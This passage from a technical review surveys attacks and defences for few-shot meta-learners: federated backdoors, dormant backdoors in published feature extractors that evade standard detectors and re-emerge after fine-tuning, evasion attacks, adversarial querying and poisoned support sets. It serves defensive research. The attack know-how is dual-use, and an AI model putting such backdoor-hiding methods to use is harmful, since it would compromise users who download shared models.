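| 30% | Ordinary fine-tuning | About 20% | About 30% | 20–30% |

Most of the protection seems to come from the random weights. With 30% of the original weights, ordinary fine-tuning did as well as similarity on Omniglot and 10 points worse on mini-ImageNet. It did considerably better on CelebA, although accuracy there was also about 10 points lower. Similarity with 60% of the original weights left the backdoor in place on two of the three collections. The cleanest comparison would apply the similarity rule to the shared weights without any blending.

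The similarity rule may still make the defence more reliable. In one run on mini-ImageNet, Chen and colleagues blended the weights, did some extra local meta-training and then used ordinary fine-tuning. Accuracy started at chance level, and the attack's success rate was high from then on. The similarity rule did not fail in this way.

If the random weights are what removes the backdoor, that would explain the loss of accuracy, because the backdoor and the useful experience from meta-training are stored in the same weights, and blending damages both. Extra meta-training on the user's own data did not restore the accuracy.

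A defence at the server reduces accuracy much less. The journal version replaced the average of the updates with the median of each weight, which discards the attacker's tripled values as outliers. This blocked the attack with only a minor loss of accuracy. However, the server then has to see each user's update, which can reveal private training images. Many federated systems encrypt the updates for that reason.

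The median also worked so well partly because the attack was crude. Lyu and colleagues tested a similar defense, the trimmed mean, which drops the largest and smallest values of each weight before averaging. On Fashion-MNIST, it cut the success rate of amplified updates to the level seen without an attack, but PFedBA still succeeded 98.6% of the time against the first-order version of federated MAML.

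### Flaws in a downloaded feature extractor

An attacker who controls a widely downloaded�pretrained feature extractor needs no access to a federation. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Transfer Learning*, point out that anyone can upload a model to platforms such as Hugging Face. An attacker could add a backdoor to a clean extractor and publish the result. Users with little computing power usually train only the last few layers, which leaves the extractor unchanged.

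Whether the flaw survives can depend on how much of the network the user retrains. *Poison-then-Hide* (Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues, 2026) cites an older attack that succeeded 99% of the time when part of the extractor stayed frozen and 0% of the time when the user fine-tuned every layer. Prototypical networks, R2-D2 and MetaOptNet never change the extractor after meta-training, so this kind of backdoor would be most likely to survive in them.

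Fine-tuning the whole network is no longer a dependable remedy, though. Jin and colleagues built a backdoor that stays dormant in the published extractor and becomes active when a user fine-tunes the extractor on clean data. In a test on aerial photographs, where a mark added to the images was meant to make the model classify them as car parks, the attack succeeded 0.01% of the time before fine-tuning and 87% afterwards. Four earlier attacks reached between 2% and 22% in the same test. The new attack's highest success rate in any setting was 97%.

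Jin and colleagues also varied how closely the victim's task matched the attacker's. They prepared the backdoor on one collection of aerial photographs and fine-tuned on another that also had a car park class. The table gives the percentage of images from other classes that the mark switched to "car park".

| Extractor | Best earlier attack | Poison-then-Hide |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, a conventional image classifier | 17.9% | 87.5% |
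| CLIP | 0.6% | 48.9% |
| DINOv2, which learns from images without labels | 5.3% | 39.7% |

The backdoor almost never worked after a larger change of task. When the attacker prepared it on photographs of house numbers and the victim fine-tuned on handwritten digits, success fell from 45% to 0.04%, even though both tasks have the same ten classes. The victim's task therefore has to include the target class and also use images that look reasonably similar to the attacker's. Chen and colleagues drew the victims' images from the same collections as the attacker's, so their study could not have revealed this limit.

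These results come from ordinary fine-tuning on full-sized datasets. A few-shot learner takes fewer steps on fewer images, so it should overwrite less of the flaw, but this is an untested guess. Jin and colleagues provide some support for it. They found that their backdoor survived better when the poisoned extractor was already good at the user's task, presumably because fine-tuning then had less to change. Meta-training also aims to produce a starting point that needs little change.

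### Checking an extractor before and during use

A user who tests a downloaded extractor may miss a dormant attack. Two standard detectors flagged none of Jin and colleagues' five dormant models, and after fine-tuning, one of the two flagged a single model. One repair method cut the attack's success rate to below 4%, but another round of clean fine-tuning raised it back to as much as 47%. Users adapt few-shot learners to every new task, so a repair has to survive many rounds of fine-tuning. A specialised tool for CLIP did better, detecting all five poisoned CLIP models and reducing the attack's success rate to about 2%, while accuracy on clean images stayed at 95%.

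Zhang and colleagues tried to remove the flaw while keeping the useful experience. Pruning suspicious parts of the network lowered accuracy and attack success together, much as random weights did for Chen and colleagues. Their own, more selective defence identifies the roughly 90% of the extractor's channels that matter most for the user's clean data, then resets and retrains the rest. To find clean data, it starts from the most trustworthy 1% of each class. A user with only five images per class cannot take 1% of them, so the method would need a different starting point for few-shot tasks.

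Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *The Platonic Defense*, propose a check that needs no labels from the user's task. Large extractors trained independently by different groups tend to agree about which images are similar. The defence learns the normal pattern of agreement and raises an alarm when the suspect extractor's output for an image does not fit the outputs of several trusted extractors. It can run on every query, so it doesn't depend on finding the flaw in advance. But it requires trusted extractors, and a user who has them could often build the few-shot classifier on one of them instead.

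## Whether robustness can be learned once and carried to new tasks

If reused experience can carry a backdoor to new tasks, it might also carry resistance to attack. A developer could build that resistance into the meta-learner once, and every user would benefit without needing more than 25 photographs. Most experiments on this question test evasion, in which the attacker alters only the queries and leaves the support set clean.

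### Ordinary meta-learners under evasion

Goldblum and colleagues attacked prototypical networks, R2-D2 and MetaOptNet after ordinary meta-training, using 20 steps of projected gradient descent and the usual perturbation limit of 8/255. On clean 5-shot mini-ImageNet tasks, the three methods classified 70 to 78% of queries correctly. Under attack they scored 0.00%, meaning at most seven of 150,000 test queries were right. The result was the same on CIFAR-FS and with one example per class. MAML scored 0.03%.

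The attacker doesn't need the model's weights. On CIFAR-FS, images crafted against a different network also reduced R2-D2's accuracy to 0.00%. Evasion attacks therefore transferred far better here than support poisoning did in Oldewage and colleagues' experiments.

MetaOptNet failed even though its support vector machine leaves a wide margin between classes. That margin is in feature space, and an ordinary feature extractor can turn a tiny change in the pixels into a large move across it.

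Another option is to apply adversarial training only during adaptation, so that the user's model learns from attacked versions of the 25 support images. This would spare the developer a compute-intensive meta-training run. When Goldblum and colleagues tried it on MAML, robust accuracy on 5-shot mini-ImageNet rose only from 0.03% to 1.55%, while clean accuracy fell from 60.3% to 32.5%. On Omniglot, robust accuracy rose from 82.3% to 87.9%, but MAML was already fairly robust there. The model apparently can't learn features that resist attack from a few training steps on 25 photographs.

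### Adversarial querying

Goldblum and colleagues' own method, adversarial querying, moves adversarial training into meta-training. Each round has four steps:

1. Draw a practice task with a support set and a query set.
2. Adapt the model to the clean support set as usual.
3. Alter the query images, within the limit, to raise the adapted model's loss as much as possible.
4. Update the shared weights to lower the loss on the altered queries, tracing the gradient back through the adaptation.

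In symbols, with A(θ, S) for the weights after adaptation to the support set S, the method looks for

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{S,(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L\big(A(\theta,S),\, x+\delta,\, y\big)\Big]$$

The maximum is the attacker's best change to a query, and the minimum is the developer's choice of shared weights. The model adapts to clean images before the attack, so the procedure penalises weights that are robust at first but lose their robustness during adaptation. The user adapts the finished meta-learner without adversarial training.

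The method attacks the queries because they stand in for the images that the adapted model will later classify, so a low loss on attacked queries is the goal itself. Attacking only the support images would instead train the learner to classify clean queries well after adapting to altered examples. Attacking both would double the number of attacks to compute in meta-training, and the user might then have to attack the support images during adaptation too.

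Even attacking only the queries adds a lot of computation, because an attack of n steps needs n extra gradient computations for each update. Measured training time rose by a factor of 1.4 for prototypical networks, 2.7 for R2-D2 and 4.7 for MetaOptNet. MetaOptNet's 60 passes would take nearly four days on four graphics cards of the period, compared with about 20 hours for ordinary meta-training.

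### How much resistance reaches new classes

The test classes are new to the meta-learner, so any robust accuracy on them comes from resistance that carried over from training. Goldblum and colleagues compared adversarial querying with robust transfer learning. Robust transfer learning applies ordinary adversarial training to the same network on all the training classes at once, then adapts it to each new task. The table gives clean and robust accuracy, in percent, on 5-shot mini-ImageNet tasks.

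| | Ordinary meta-training | Robust transfer learning | Adversarial querying |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAML | 60.3 / 0.03 | 32.8 / 18.0 | 33.5 / 23.1 |
| Prototypical networks | 70.2 / 0.00 | 31.1 / 22.3 | 52.0 / 28.0 |
| R2-D2 | 73.0 / 0.00 | 39.1 / 25.3 | 57.9 / 31.5 |
| MetaOptNet | 78.1 / 0.00 | 50.2 / 22.5 | 60.7 / 28.1 |

Adversarial querying gave the higher clean and robust accuracy for all four methods. Robustness carries over to new classes, and training on few-shot tasks helps it transfer.

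However, the robustness that carries over is modest. A learner that assigned every query to the same class would score 20% with or without an attack. R2-D2 with adversarial querying scored 11.5 points above that baseline under attack, and MAML only 3. R2-D2 also lost 15 points of clean accuracy, and MAML lost 27.

With one example per class, the benefit on mini-ImageNet disappeared. Robust accuracy was between 17.7 and 20.6% for the four methods, about what always giving the same answer would achieve. For prototypical networks, robust transfer learning was slightly ahead, at 18.1% against 17.7%. On CIFAR-FS, which is easier, one-shot robust accuracy with adversarial querying ranged from 26 to 32%. With five examples per class, R2-D2 reached 44.8%.

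Some defences appear to work only because they make gradients useless to the attacker, so Goldblum and colleagues tried other attacks on R2-D2. Restarting the attack from 20 random points lowered its robust accuracy on mini-ImageNet only from 31.5% to 30.3%. On CIFAR-FS, its accuracy was 59.7% against images crafted to fool a different network, well above the 44.8% it scored when the attacker used R2-D2's own gradients. If the defence had only hidden the gradients, the images from the other network would probably have lowered accuracy more than the direct attack did.

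Attacking the support images as well as the queries during meta-training did not help on 5-shot tasks. On mini-ImageNet, MAML's robust accuracy was 22.6%, compared with 23.1% when only the queries were attacked, and its clean accuracy fell from 33.5% to 30.0%. On Omniglot, robust accuracy dropped from 95.9% to 77.7%, apparently because the model had come to depend on altered support images. Robust accuracy recovered only if the user also applied adversarial training during adaptation.

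Cleaning each query before classification did not replace robust meta-training either. Goldblum and colleagues tested two such filters on an ordinary R2-D2 model. DefenseGAN replaces an image with the nearest one that a generative network can produce, while the other removes noise and then restores detail. Both cut clean accuracy on CIFAR-FS from 82.8% to 35.2%, and robust accuracy reached only 28.1% and 23.0%. The filters had an unfair advantage, because their networks had trained on all 100 classes, including the test classes.

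### An earlier defence and a stronger attack

ADML (adversarial meta-learner), an earlier variant of MAML, had much better reported results. For each practice task, ADML adapts the starting weights twice, once to clean support images and once to altered ones. It then evaluates the model adapted to altered images on clean queries and the model adapted to clean images on altered queries, and updates the starting weights to reduce both losses.

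In *Adversarial Meta-Learning* (2018), Yin, Tang and colleagues reported that altered queries lowered MAML's accuracy on 5-shot mini-ImageNet tasks from 61.5% to 36.7%, but ADML's only from 59.4% to 57.0%. Goldblum and colleagues built their own version of ADML and attacked it with 20 steps of projected gradient descent. Its accuracy was 47.8% on clean data and 18.5% under attack, which is slightly worse than always giving the same answer.

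Yin and colleagues had used a one-step attack, which computes the gradient once and moves every pixel value by the full permitted amount. Their own results suggest that this attack was too weak. On 5-shot CIFAR-100 tasks, ADML scored 65.7% against perturbations of size 2 but only 59.2% against perturbations a tenth as large. An attacker allowed to make large changes can also make small ones, so raising the limit can never improve the true worst-case accuracy. The one-step attack at size 2 therefore missed images within its limit that would have done more harm. ADML had trained on perturbations of exactly that size and had probably learned to recognise their pattern.

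### Hardening only the outer update

MAML learns at two levels, and a developer could add adversarial training to either or both. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *On Fast Adversarial Robustness Adaptation in Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning*, compared these options. In their formulation, the outer update lowers a weighted sum of two losses on the query set:

$$L_{\text{clean}}(\theta') + \gamma\, L_{\text{attacked}}(\theta')$$

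Here θ′ denotes the adapted weights, and γ sets the importance of robustness. The inner loop can include a similar term for attacked support images. Adversarial querying drops the clean loss from the outer update.

Hardening both levels gave nearly the same robust accuracy as hardening the outer update alone, across a range of attack strengths. Adversarial training during the user's adaptation also made little difference, raising robust accuracy from 22.9% to 23.5% and lowering clean accuracy from 40.9% to 39.6%. These results agree with Goldblum and colleagues' finding that training on attacked support images is unnecessary for resisting evasion.

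The next table gives results on 1-shot mini-ImageNet tasks. The limit on the attacker was 2/255, a quarter of the limit Goldblum and colleagues used, so these figures aren't comparable with theirs.

| | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Minutes per training pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAML | 43.6% | 3.2% | 42 |
| Adversarial querying | 29.6% | 24.9% | 52 |
| Hardened outer update, γ = 0.2 | 40.9% | 22.9% | 54 |
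| The same, with a one-step attack in training | 40.8% | 23.0% | 44 |
| The same, adapting only the last layer | 37.5% | 22.7% | 36 |
| One-step attack plus contrastive learning | 38.6% | 26.8% | Not reported |

Keeping the clean loss in the sum recovered 11 points of clean accuracy and lowered robust accuracy by 2 points. Much of the drop in clean accuracy that adversarial querying causes in MAML therefore seems avoidable. Using a one-step attack in meta-training saved time without making the learner weaker. The one-step attack is less of a concern here than in ADML's evaluation, because Wang and colleagues measured robust accuracy with a ten-step attack.

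The best version added contrastive learning, which requires no labels. It trains the feature extractor to give similar vectors to different versions of one image, such as a cropped copy and an attacked copy, and different vectors to different images. On 5-shot CIFAR-FS tasks, the advantage over adversarial querying was smaller, with 58.0% clean accuracy and 35.3% robust accuracy compared with 52.3% and 34.0%.

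Wang and colleagues also offer some evidence that the resistance lies in the features the network learns. They altered images to activate a single feature as strongly as possible. The changes looked meaningless to a person when the network was trained with ordinary MAML, but followed the outlines of objects when it was trained with the hardened versions. Such features would also be useful for new classes, which may be why some of the resistance carries over.

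If the resistance is in the feature extractor, adaptation might damage it by changing the extractor's weights. Goldblum and colleagues found support for this on 5-shot tasks, where adapting only the last layer of MAML with adversarial querying raised clean accuracy from 33.5% to 40.1% and robust accuracy from 23.1% to 25.2%. Freezing the extractor would then preserve resistance in the same way that it preserves a backdoor. But in Wang and colleagues' experiment, adapting only the last layer lowered clean accuracy by 3 points and did not improve robust accuracy. The two experiments differ in the number of examples, the attacker's limit and the training loss, and it isn't clear which difference explains the conflicting results.

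### Hellinger-distance aggregation

More recent figures look far better. ANROT-HELANet, which Lee, Dam and colleagues (2025), in *ANROT-HELANet*, introduced, represents each class as a probability distribution over feature vectors instead of a single prototype. It assigns a query to the class with the smallest Hellinger distance, defined for two distributions p and q by

$$D_H^2(p,q) = 1 - \int \sqrt{p(z)\,q(z)}\,dz$$

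The distance between two distributions is 0 when they are identical and 1 when they do not overlap. Meta-training mixes ordinary images, attacked images and images with random noise. On 5-shot mini-ImageNet tasks, Lee and colleagues report 78.0% accuracy under attack at a perturbation size of 0.10 and 66.0% at 0.30. Without adversarial training, accuracy was 50.5% and 35.6%.

These numbers do not show that the problem is close to solved, because the attack seems to have been much weaker than the one Goldblum and colleagues used. Their attack reduced every ordinary learner's accuracy to about zero with a pixel limit of 8/255. A limit of 0.30 would be almost ten times as large on a scale from 0 to 1, yet a network without adversarial training still scored 35.6%. The attack used only one step, like the one in ADML's evaluation. The paper also describes adding the perturbation to the network's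 internal feature maps, in which case 0.30 isn't a limit on pixels.

It is also uncertain how much the Hellinger distance contributes to robustness. Replacing it with the more common Kullback–Leibler divergence lowered accuracy on the standard benchmark from 88.1% to 78.3%, but Lee and colleagues do not report how the two versions compare as attacks get stronger. They suggest that the distance helps with outliers, but the method still locates each class by averaging the feature vectors of its support images, so one extreme example can move the average. A projected gradient descent attack on the pixels, with 20 or more steps and a limit of 8/255, would show whether ANROT-HELANet improves on adversarial querying.

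### Learning to resist ongoing poisoning

Meta-learning can also prepare a learner for poisoning. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (Bose, Lessard and colleagues, 2025) considers a system that updates after every new example, such as one that learns from users' ratings of a chatbot. An attacker watches the system learn and supplies a small share of the examples, choosing each poisoned example based on what the system has learned so far. Earlier work had shown that such an attacker can do more damage than one who must poison a dataset in advance.

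What the learner carries to a new task in this case is a choice of settings φ, such as its step size. Bose and colleagues choose them by minimising an average over practice tasks:

$$\min_\phi\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{tasks}}\big[\,b(\phi) + \kappa\, c(\phi)\,\big]$$

The first term, b, is the loss when nobody attacks. The second, c, is a proven upper bound, or certificate, on the average loss that any such attacker can cause in the long run. κ sets how much c counts.

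A linear classifier shows why training settings affect robustness. Let η be the step size and σ the strength of a penalty on large weights, and suppose no feature vector is longer than 1. Each update multiplies the weights by 1 − ση and then adds a vector of length at most η. If the weights start with length at most 1/σ, their length never exceeds 1/σ, whatever data the attacker sends. The classifier's loss on any example is then at most 1 + 1/σ. Over the range of penalties that Bose and colleagues tried, from 0.003 to 0.06, this crude limit falls from about 334 to less than 18. Their certificate is a more careful calculation that also uses the attacker's share of the data. A stronger penalty also makes it harder to fit honest examples, so meta-learning uses the practice tasks to find a good balance.

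In one experiment, they chose the settings on four pairs of handwritten digits, such as 4 and 9, and then used those settings to tell 1 from 7 while an attacker controlled between 1 and 5% of the data. The damage from three kinds of attack stayed below the certificate. They also applied the method to a model that predicts how helpful people will find a chatbot's answers, and settings with poor certificates were more vulnerable to actual attacks.

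The certificate depends on the task's own clean data, so the settings carry over to a new task without a guarantee. The proofs cover only linear classifiers and the estimation of averages. A linear classifier on a frozen feature extractor would qualify, so the approach is relevant to systems that refit only their last layer. But the bound applies to a long stream of examples and doesn't cover a learner that adapts once to 25 photographs.

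### Altered queries and bad support sets

Resistance to altered queries partly carried over to new classes, but when Agarwal and colleagues directly tested worst-case support sets, extra training protected only the training classes. This is probably because the two kinds of resistance require different things of the feature extractor. To resist altered queries, it has to give nearly the same vector to an image and a slightly altered copy. It can learn this partly from general properties of images, for example by relying more on outlines than on fine texture. To resist a worst-case support set of genuine photographs, it has to form tight clusters even for new classes, and two photographs of beds can differ far more than a photograph and its altered copy.

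If this explanation is right, support sets with small pixel changes should fall between the two cases. If adversarial querying reduces how far the feature vectors of altered queries move, it should do the same for altered support images, because the same extractor processes both. But adversarial querying would offer little protection against an attacker who selects unaltered photographs.

Yin and colleagues' results are consistent with this. When they altered all 25 support images and left the queries clean, MAML's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 41.5%, but ADML's fell only from 59.4% to 58.1%. However, they altered each image to raise the loss on that image, much as in Oldewage and colleagues' swap attack, rather than to disrupt learning. A proper test would attack a learner trained with adversarial querying using support images crafted as Xu and colleagues did, by following the gradient through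 adaptation. Goldblum and colleagues tested their learners only on altered queries.

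## Whether gradient-based or metric-based methods hold up better

Adversarial querying helps both families of meta-learner, but a developer still has to choose between them. If one breaks more easily, the developer has reason to avoid it wherever outsiders can supply examples. Xu and colleagues compared the families by altering support images for MAML, SNAIL and prototypical networks on Omniglot.

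### One attack on three learners

MAML, SNAIL and prototypical networks all lost accuracy in Xu and colleagues' experiment. The accuracy of MAML with one adaptation step fell from 99.0% to 77.8% when they altered five of the 25 support images. They show the results for the other two learners only as graphs, so the experiment is good evidence that neither is immune but doesn't support a precise ranking.

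The learners differed more clearly when Xu and colleagues altered the images of one class to make the model fail on another. This attack worked against SNAIL and MAML but hardly affected prototypical networks. The harm to MAML was most obvious with a single adaptation step.

The difference could matter to someone who gets examples from several places. Suppose a user photographs the beds and snails but downloads the telephone pictures. With MAML, an attacker who controls the download can also damage the bed and snail classes, whereas with a prototypical network the damage may stay within the telephone class.

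### What a class average protects

The likely reason is that an altered telephone picture moves only the telephone prototype, which does not affect the choice between "bed" and "snail", while in MAML the same picture changes weights that all five classes share.

SNAIL also mixes the classes. It processes the support images as one sequence, so an altered image can change how the network represents the images that come after it. Its attention weights add up to one, so more weight on one image leaves less for the others. Matching networks use similar weights, but in their basic form they should behave more like prototypical networks, because extra weight on a telephone picture shrinks the totals for "bed" and "snail" by the same factor and leaves their order unchanged.

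The protection doesn't cover comparisons that involve the altered class. If an attacker moves the telephone prototype into the region where beds lie, the model will start to label beds as telephones, even though the bed prototype hasn't moved.

To estimate roughly how bad this could get, suppose the feature vectors of beds form a round Gaussian cloud in 64 dimensions, with standard deviation σ in each. The bed prototype averages only five pictures, so it typically misses the true centre of the cloud by about 3.6σ. If an attacker gives all five telephone pictures feature vectors like those of ordinary beds, the telephone prototype is just as close to the centre, and about half of the bed queries are classified as telephones. If the attacker knew the true centre and put the telephone prototype there, about 96% of bed queries would be closer to it than to the real bed prototype.

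Averaging by class therefore does not fully explain what Xu and colleagues observed. The attack must also have failed to move the altered images far enough in feature space. This is harder to do on Omniglot because its classes are so well separated. On photographs, Goldblum and colleagues found that changes of 8/255 per pixel could push practically every query across a class boundary. Support images pass through the same feature extractor and can presumably be moved as far, so the result for prototypical networks may not carry over to photographs.

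### How much MAML differs from a prototype classifier

The explanation also assumes that MAML changes its shared weights. In *Rapid Learning or Feature Reuse?* (2020), Raghu and colleagues compared MAML's features before and after adaptation. According to Huisman and colleagues, Raghu's group found that the final layer changes most and the rest of the network barely changes. MAML therefore mostly reuses the features it learned in meta-training.

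If the feature extractor stays put, MAML only refits a last layer, and in one special case this makes it almost a prototypical network. Let the last layer start with all its weights at zero, so that the model initially considers all N classes equally likely, and take one gradient step on that layer alone. With the same number of examples per class, the new weights for class k are

$$V_k = \frac{\alpha}{N}\,(c_k - \bar c)$$

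where $c_k$ is the class's prototype and $\bar c$ the average of all the support vectors. The score of class k for a query x is $V_k \cdot f(x)$. Since $\bar c$ changes every class's score by the same amount, the model picks the class with the largest $c_k \cdot f(x)$. A prototypical network picks the class with the largest $2c_k \cdot f(x) - \|c_k\|^2$. The two rules agree whenever the prototypes all have the same length.

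In this special case, a telephone picture can't affect the choice between "bed" and "snail". Ordinary MAML loses that protection because its last layer doesn't start at zero. Suppose the starting model gives an altered telephone picture $\tilde x$ the probabilities $p_{\text{bed}}$ and $p_{\text{snail}}$. In one step, with n support images, the picture contributes

$$-\frac{\alpha}{n}\,(p_{\text{bed}} - p_{\text{snail}})\,f(\tilde x)$$

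to the difference between the weights for "bed" and "snail". The picture therefore affects this choice whenever the starting model finds it more like one than the other, and an attacker can arrange that. Further steps mix the classes even if the layer did start at zero, because the model's errors on the bed pictures then depend on what it learned from the telephones.

The harm that Xu and colleagues found could therefore come from the last layer, the shared feature extractor or both. Repeating their attack on a version of MAML that adapts only its last layer would help separate the two. If most of the harm to other classes remained, changes to the extractor could not be the main cause. The finding about feature reuse doesn't show which is responsible, because it concerns ordinary support sets, and images crafted to do damage may move the extractor's weights further than clean ones.

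Feature reuse also narrows the difference between the two families when the extractor contains a backdoor. A prototypical network keeps the backdoor because it doesn't change the extractor during adaptation, while MAML could in principle overwrite it. But if adaptation barely changes the extractor, MAML would probably keep the backdoor too. This is consistent with Chen and colleagues' result for Reptile, where 500 fine-tuning steps on clean images did little to weaken the backdoor.

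### Wrong labels in meta-training

Meta-training data can contain errors even without an attacker. In *BATMAN-CLR*, Galjaard, Birke and colleagues (2023) used randomly mislabeled data to meta-train four gradient-based learners: Reptile, first-order MAML, and the variants iMAML and Eigen-Reptile. They replaced a share of the labels in both the support and query sets, then tested the learners on correctly labeled 5-way 5-shot tasks.

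On CIFAR-FS, accuracy fell by an average of 10.1% of its original value with 30% wrong labels and 27.4% with 60%. For example, Eigen-Reptile's accuracy fell from 65.3% to 52.7% with 60% wrong labels, a loss of 12.6 percentage points, which the paper reports as 19.3%. At clean accuracies of about 65 to 70%, the average losses are roughly 7 and 18 points. The average falls on Omniglot were smaller, at 8.1% and 17.0%.

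The ranking of the four learners depended on the amount of noise and the dataset. On CIFAR-FS, first-order MAML held up best with 30% wrong labels, with accuracy falling only from 69.5% to 65.2%. With 60% wrong labels, its accuracy fell to 40.3%, and Eigen-Reptile, which was designed to withstand noise, lost the least. On Omniglot with 60% wrong labels, however, Eigen-Reptile lost 20 points and first-order MAML only 9. The study included no metric-based learner, so its results don't show which family holds up better. But two gradient-based methods can differ a great deal, so one of them doesn't reliably represent the whole family.

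Random noise also differs from an attack. Wrong labels scattered over all classes pull the weights in many directions, so much of their effect cancels. Only a large share of them does serious damage, and that damage lowers accuracy everywhere. An attacker, however, can make every wrong label pull the same way. Chen and colleagues' backdoor worked on most marked Omniglot images but barely lowered accuracy on ordinary images. A learner that tolerates random errors may have no resistance to such an attack.

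Galjaard and colleagues reduced the effect of noise by making meta-training depend less on labels. Their method takes one image from each labelled class, makes two randomly altered copies of it and applies contrastive learning to them. The two copies always belong to the same class, even if the label is wrong. With 60% of labels wrong, the method limited the loss to 2.5 points on Omniglot, 9.4 on CIFAR-FS and 1.1 on mini-ImageNet.

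The method shapes distances between images, much as meta-training does for a metric-based learner, and then adds a last layer that starts at zero. It might also weaken a backdoor that relies on false labels, because nothing in the training would pull a marked image of a boat towards the images of foxes. But it would not stop the attacker in Chen and colleagues' experiments, who trained a private copy of the model and could ignore any method the other users agreed on.

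### Results for each threat

Xu and colleagues print no accuracy for prototypical networks in their experiment, but Oldewage and colleagues tested a similar learner. They switched off the FiLM layers in Simple CNAPs, so that the feature extractor no longer changed with the task and the learner classified by class averages alone. When they attacked this version directly on ImageNet, changing each pixel value by up to 10% of its range, accuracy fell from 54.1% to 16.0%. The simpler swap attack lowered it only to 50.9%, so a test that used only swapped images would have made the learner seem robust.

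The table compares this result with results for other threats. Each arrow runs from normal accuracy to accuracy under the threat, in percent. All figures except the ImageNet one are for 5-way 5-shot tasks on mini-ImageNet. Agarwal and colleagues report the figures for chosen real examples, Xu and colleagues those for MAML with altered support images, Chen and colleagues those for poisoned meta-training, and Goldblum and colleagues those for altered queries.

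| Threat | Gradient-based | Metric-based |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen real examples | MAML: 57.7 → 10.2 | Prototypical networks: 70.6 → 9.5 |
| Altered support images | MAML, 10 of 25 images: 63.3 → 16.2 | Class averages on a fixed extractor, ImageNet: 54.1 → 16.0 |
| Poisoned meta-training | Reptile: 55% of new marked images misclassified | Not tested |
| Altered query inputs | MAML: 60.3 → 0.03 | Prototypical networks: 70.2 → 0.00 |

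"Not tested" means Chen and colleagues attacked only a gradient-based learner. In the other three rows, both families end up at about the same accuracy. Neither family offers real protection against a capable attacker who knows the model, but a moderate difference between them is still possible given these figures.

The row for altered queries is the fairest comparison, because Goldblum and colleagues ran the same attack on both learners. But the attack was too strong to show a difference between them. A tighter limit on the pixel changes might reveal one. After adversarial querying, prototypical networks were more accurate under attack than MAML, but they were also much more accurate on clean images.

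Differences in clean accuracy also affect the first row. MAML and prototypical networks are level in accuracy after the attack, but MAML looks more robust when measured by the drop, 47.5 points against 61.1, because its clean accuracy was lower. With ten examples per class, MAML's worst-case accuracy on mini-ImageNet was 20.9%, compared with 15.4% for prototypical networks and 9.7% for Meta-Curvature, a variant of MAML. On CIFAR-FS, prototypical networks were slightly ahead of MAML. Agarwal and colleagues saw no difference between methods that adapt the whole network and methods that adapt only the last layer.

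Much of the gap in clean accuracy may come from the networks used rather than the type of method. In the first row, MAML and prototypical networks are 13 points apart on clean tasks, but in Bertinetto and colleagues' figures for the same benchmark they are about 2 points apart. Huisman and colleagues raise the same problem for few-shot research in general, citing an earlier comparison in which MAML often beat ordinary fine-tuning when both used a shallow network, but the advantage shrank and sometimes reversed with a deeper one. The choice of network may therefore also affect which method is more robust.

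The second row has more problems than the others. It combines two photo datasets, two limits on pixel changes and two kinds of task. Xu and colleagues also left out tasks on which MAML did poorly before the attack.

Even identical settings would not guarantee attacks of equal strength. MAML's adaptation steps complicate the attacker's gradient, so a search of the same length may find a weaker attack and make MAML look more robust than it is. Searches can also miss the strongest attacks on methods that use class averages. When Oldewage and colleagues raised their limit from 10% to 30% of the pixel range, accuracy under attack rose from 16.0% to 20.1%. The larger limit still allows every attack that the smaller one did, so the second search must have missed stronger attacks.

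How a developer trains the learner may matter more than whether it is gradient-based or metric-based. In an earlier workshop paper on the same attack, *Attacking Few-Shot Classifiers with Adversarial Support Poisoning*, Oldewage, Bronskill and Turner (2021) tested a variety of few-shot learners and found that even a few malicious examples significantly lowered accuracy. They also proposed a form of adversarial training that significantly improved robustness against both poisoning and evasion.

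### Fixed and adaptive prototypes on one extractor

In *Query-Conditioned Prototype Adaptation for Cross-Domain Few-Shot Learning*, Karania and Maul (2026) avoided the problem of different networks by giving every method the same frozen feature extractor, a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet. They compared fixed and adaptive prototypes. Fixed prototypes are the usual class averages. For adaptive prototypes, a small transformer first processes the query together with all the support vectors, and the learner then averages the transformed vectors of each class, so every query gets its own prototypes. Both methods are metric-based, and neither changes its weights for a new task.

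A robustness test on satellite photographs, with five examples per class, changed the brightness and contrast of all support and query images and added random noise. At the third of five severity levels, adaptive prototypes were on average 0.26 points less accurate than fixed ones. At the two highest levels, they were 0.75 and 1.02 points more accurate on average, and they were ahead in all five training runs. When only brightness and contrast changed, fixed prototypes mostly did better or tied. These differences are very small compared with the damage an attacker can do.

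A second test, on mini-ImageNet, added noise only to the support images. Both methods classify about 98% of clean queries correctly, but under heavy noise accuracy fell to 55.7% with fixed prototypes and 47.5% with adaptive ones. This is weaker evidence, because it comes from a single trained model, and Karania and Maul kept the query's vector from a run with clean support images, which the system would not do in normal use. Still, adaptive prototypes are not computed separately for each class. The transformer mixes all the support vectors before averaging, so an altered telephone picture can also move the bed prototype. The test cannot isolate the effect of this mixing, because the noise affected every class.

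The same test measured how well averaging cancels noise. If noise moved five feature vectors by equal distances in unrelated directions, their average would move about 45% as far as a single vector. But fixed prototypes moved 66% as far with moderate noise and 79% with heavy noise. Even random pixel noise therefore pushes the vectors partly in a common direction, so averaging cancels less of it. An attacker who controls all five pictures can try to align the movements completely, and averaging would then cancel nothing.

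A researcher could also use the shared extractor to compare gradient-based and metric-based methods. One version would classify images using class averages and the other using a last layer trained by gradient steps, and the researcher would craft support images against each. Each search for these images would have to continue until more steps and restarts no longer lowered accuracy, because a weak search could make one version look more robust than it is.

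## Whether a small set of examples is easier to protect

Neither gradient-based nor metric-based learners can resist a well-made poisoned support set, so a user may do better to keep bad examples out. That looks easy with 25 photographs. At ten seconds each, checking them all takes about four minutes, while checking a million would take 116 days without a break. The user also chose the five classes and knows what belongs in them. A single mislabelled picture makes up a fifth of its class, so it is easier to spot than it would be in a large class.

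The main objection to the concern about fast adaptation is that a small set of examples is easier to protect. If inspection works, ordinary safeguards remove much of the danger, and a user is safer with 25 examples than with a million. Experiments with backdoors partly support this objection.

### Standard backdoors on 25 images

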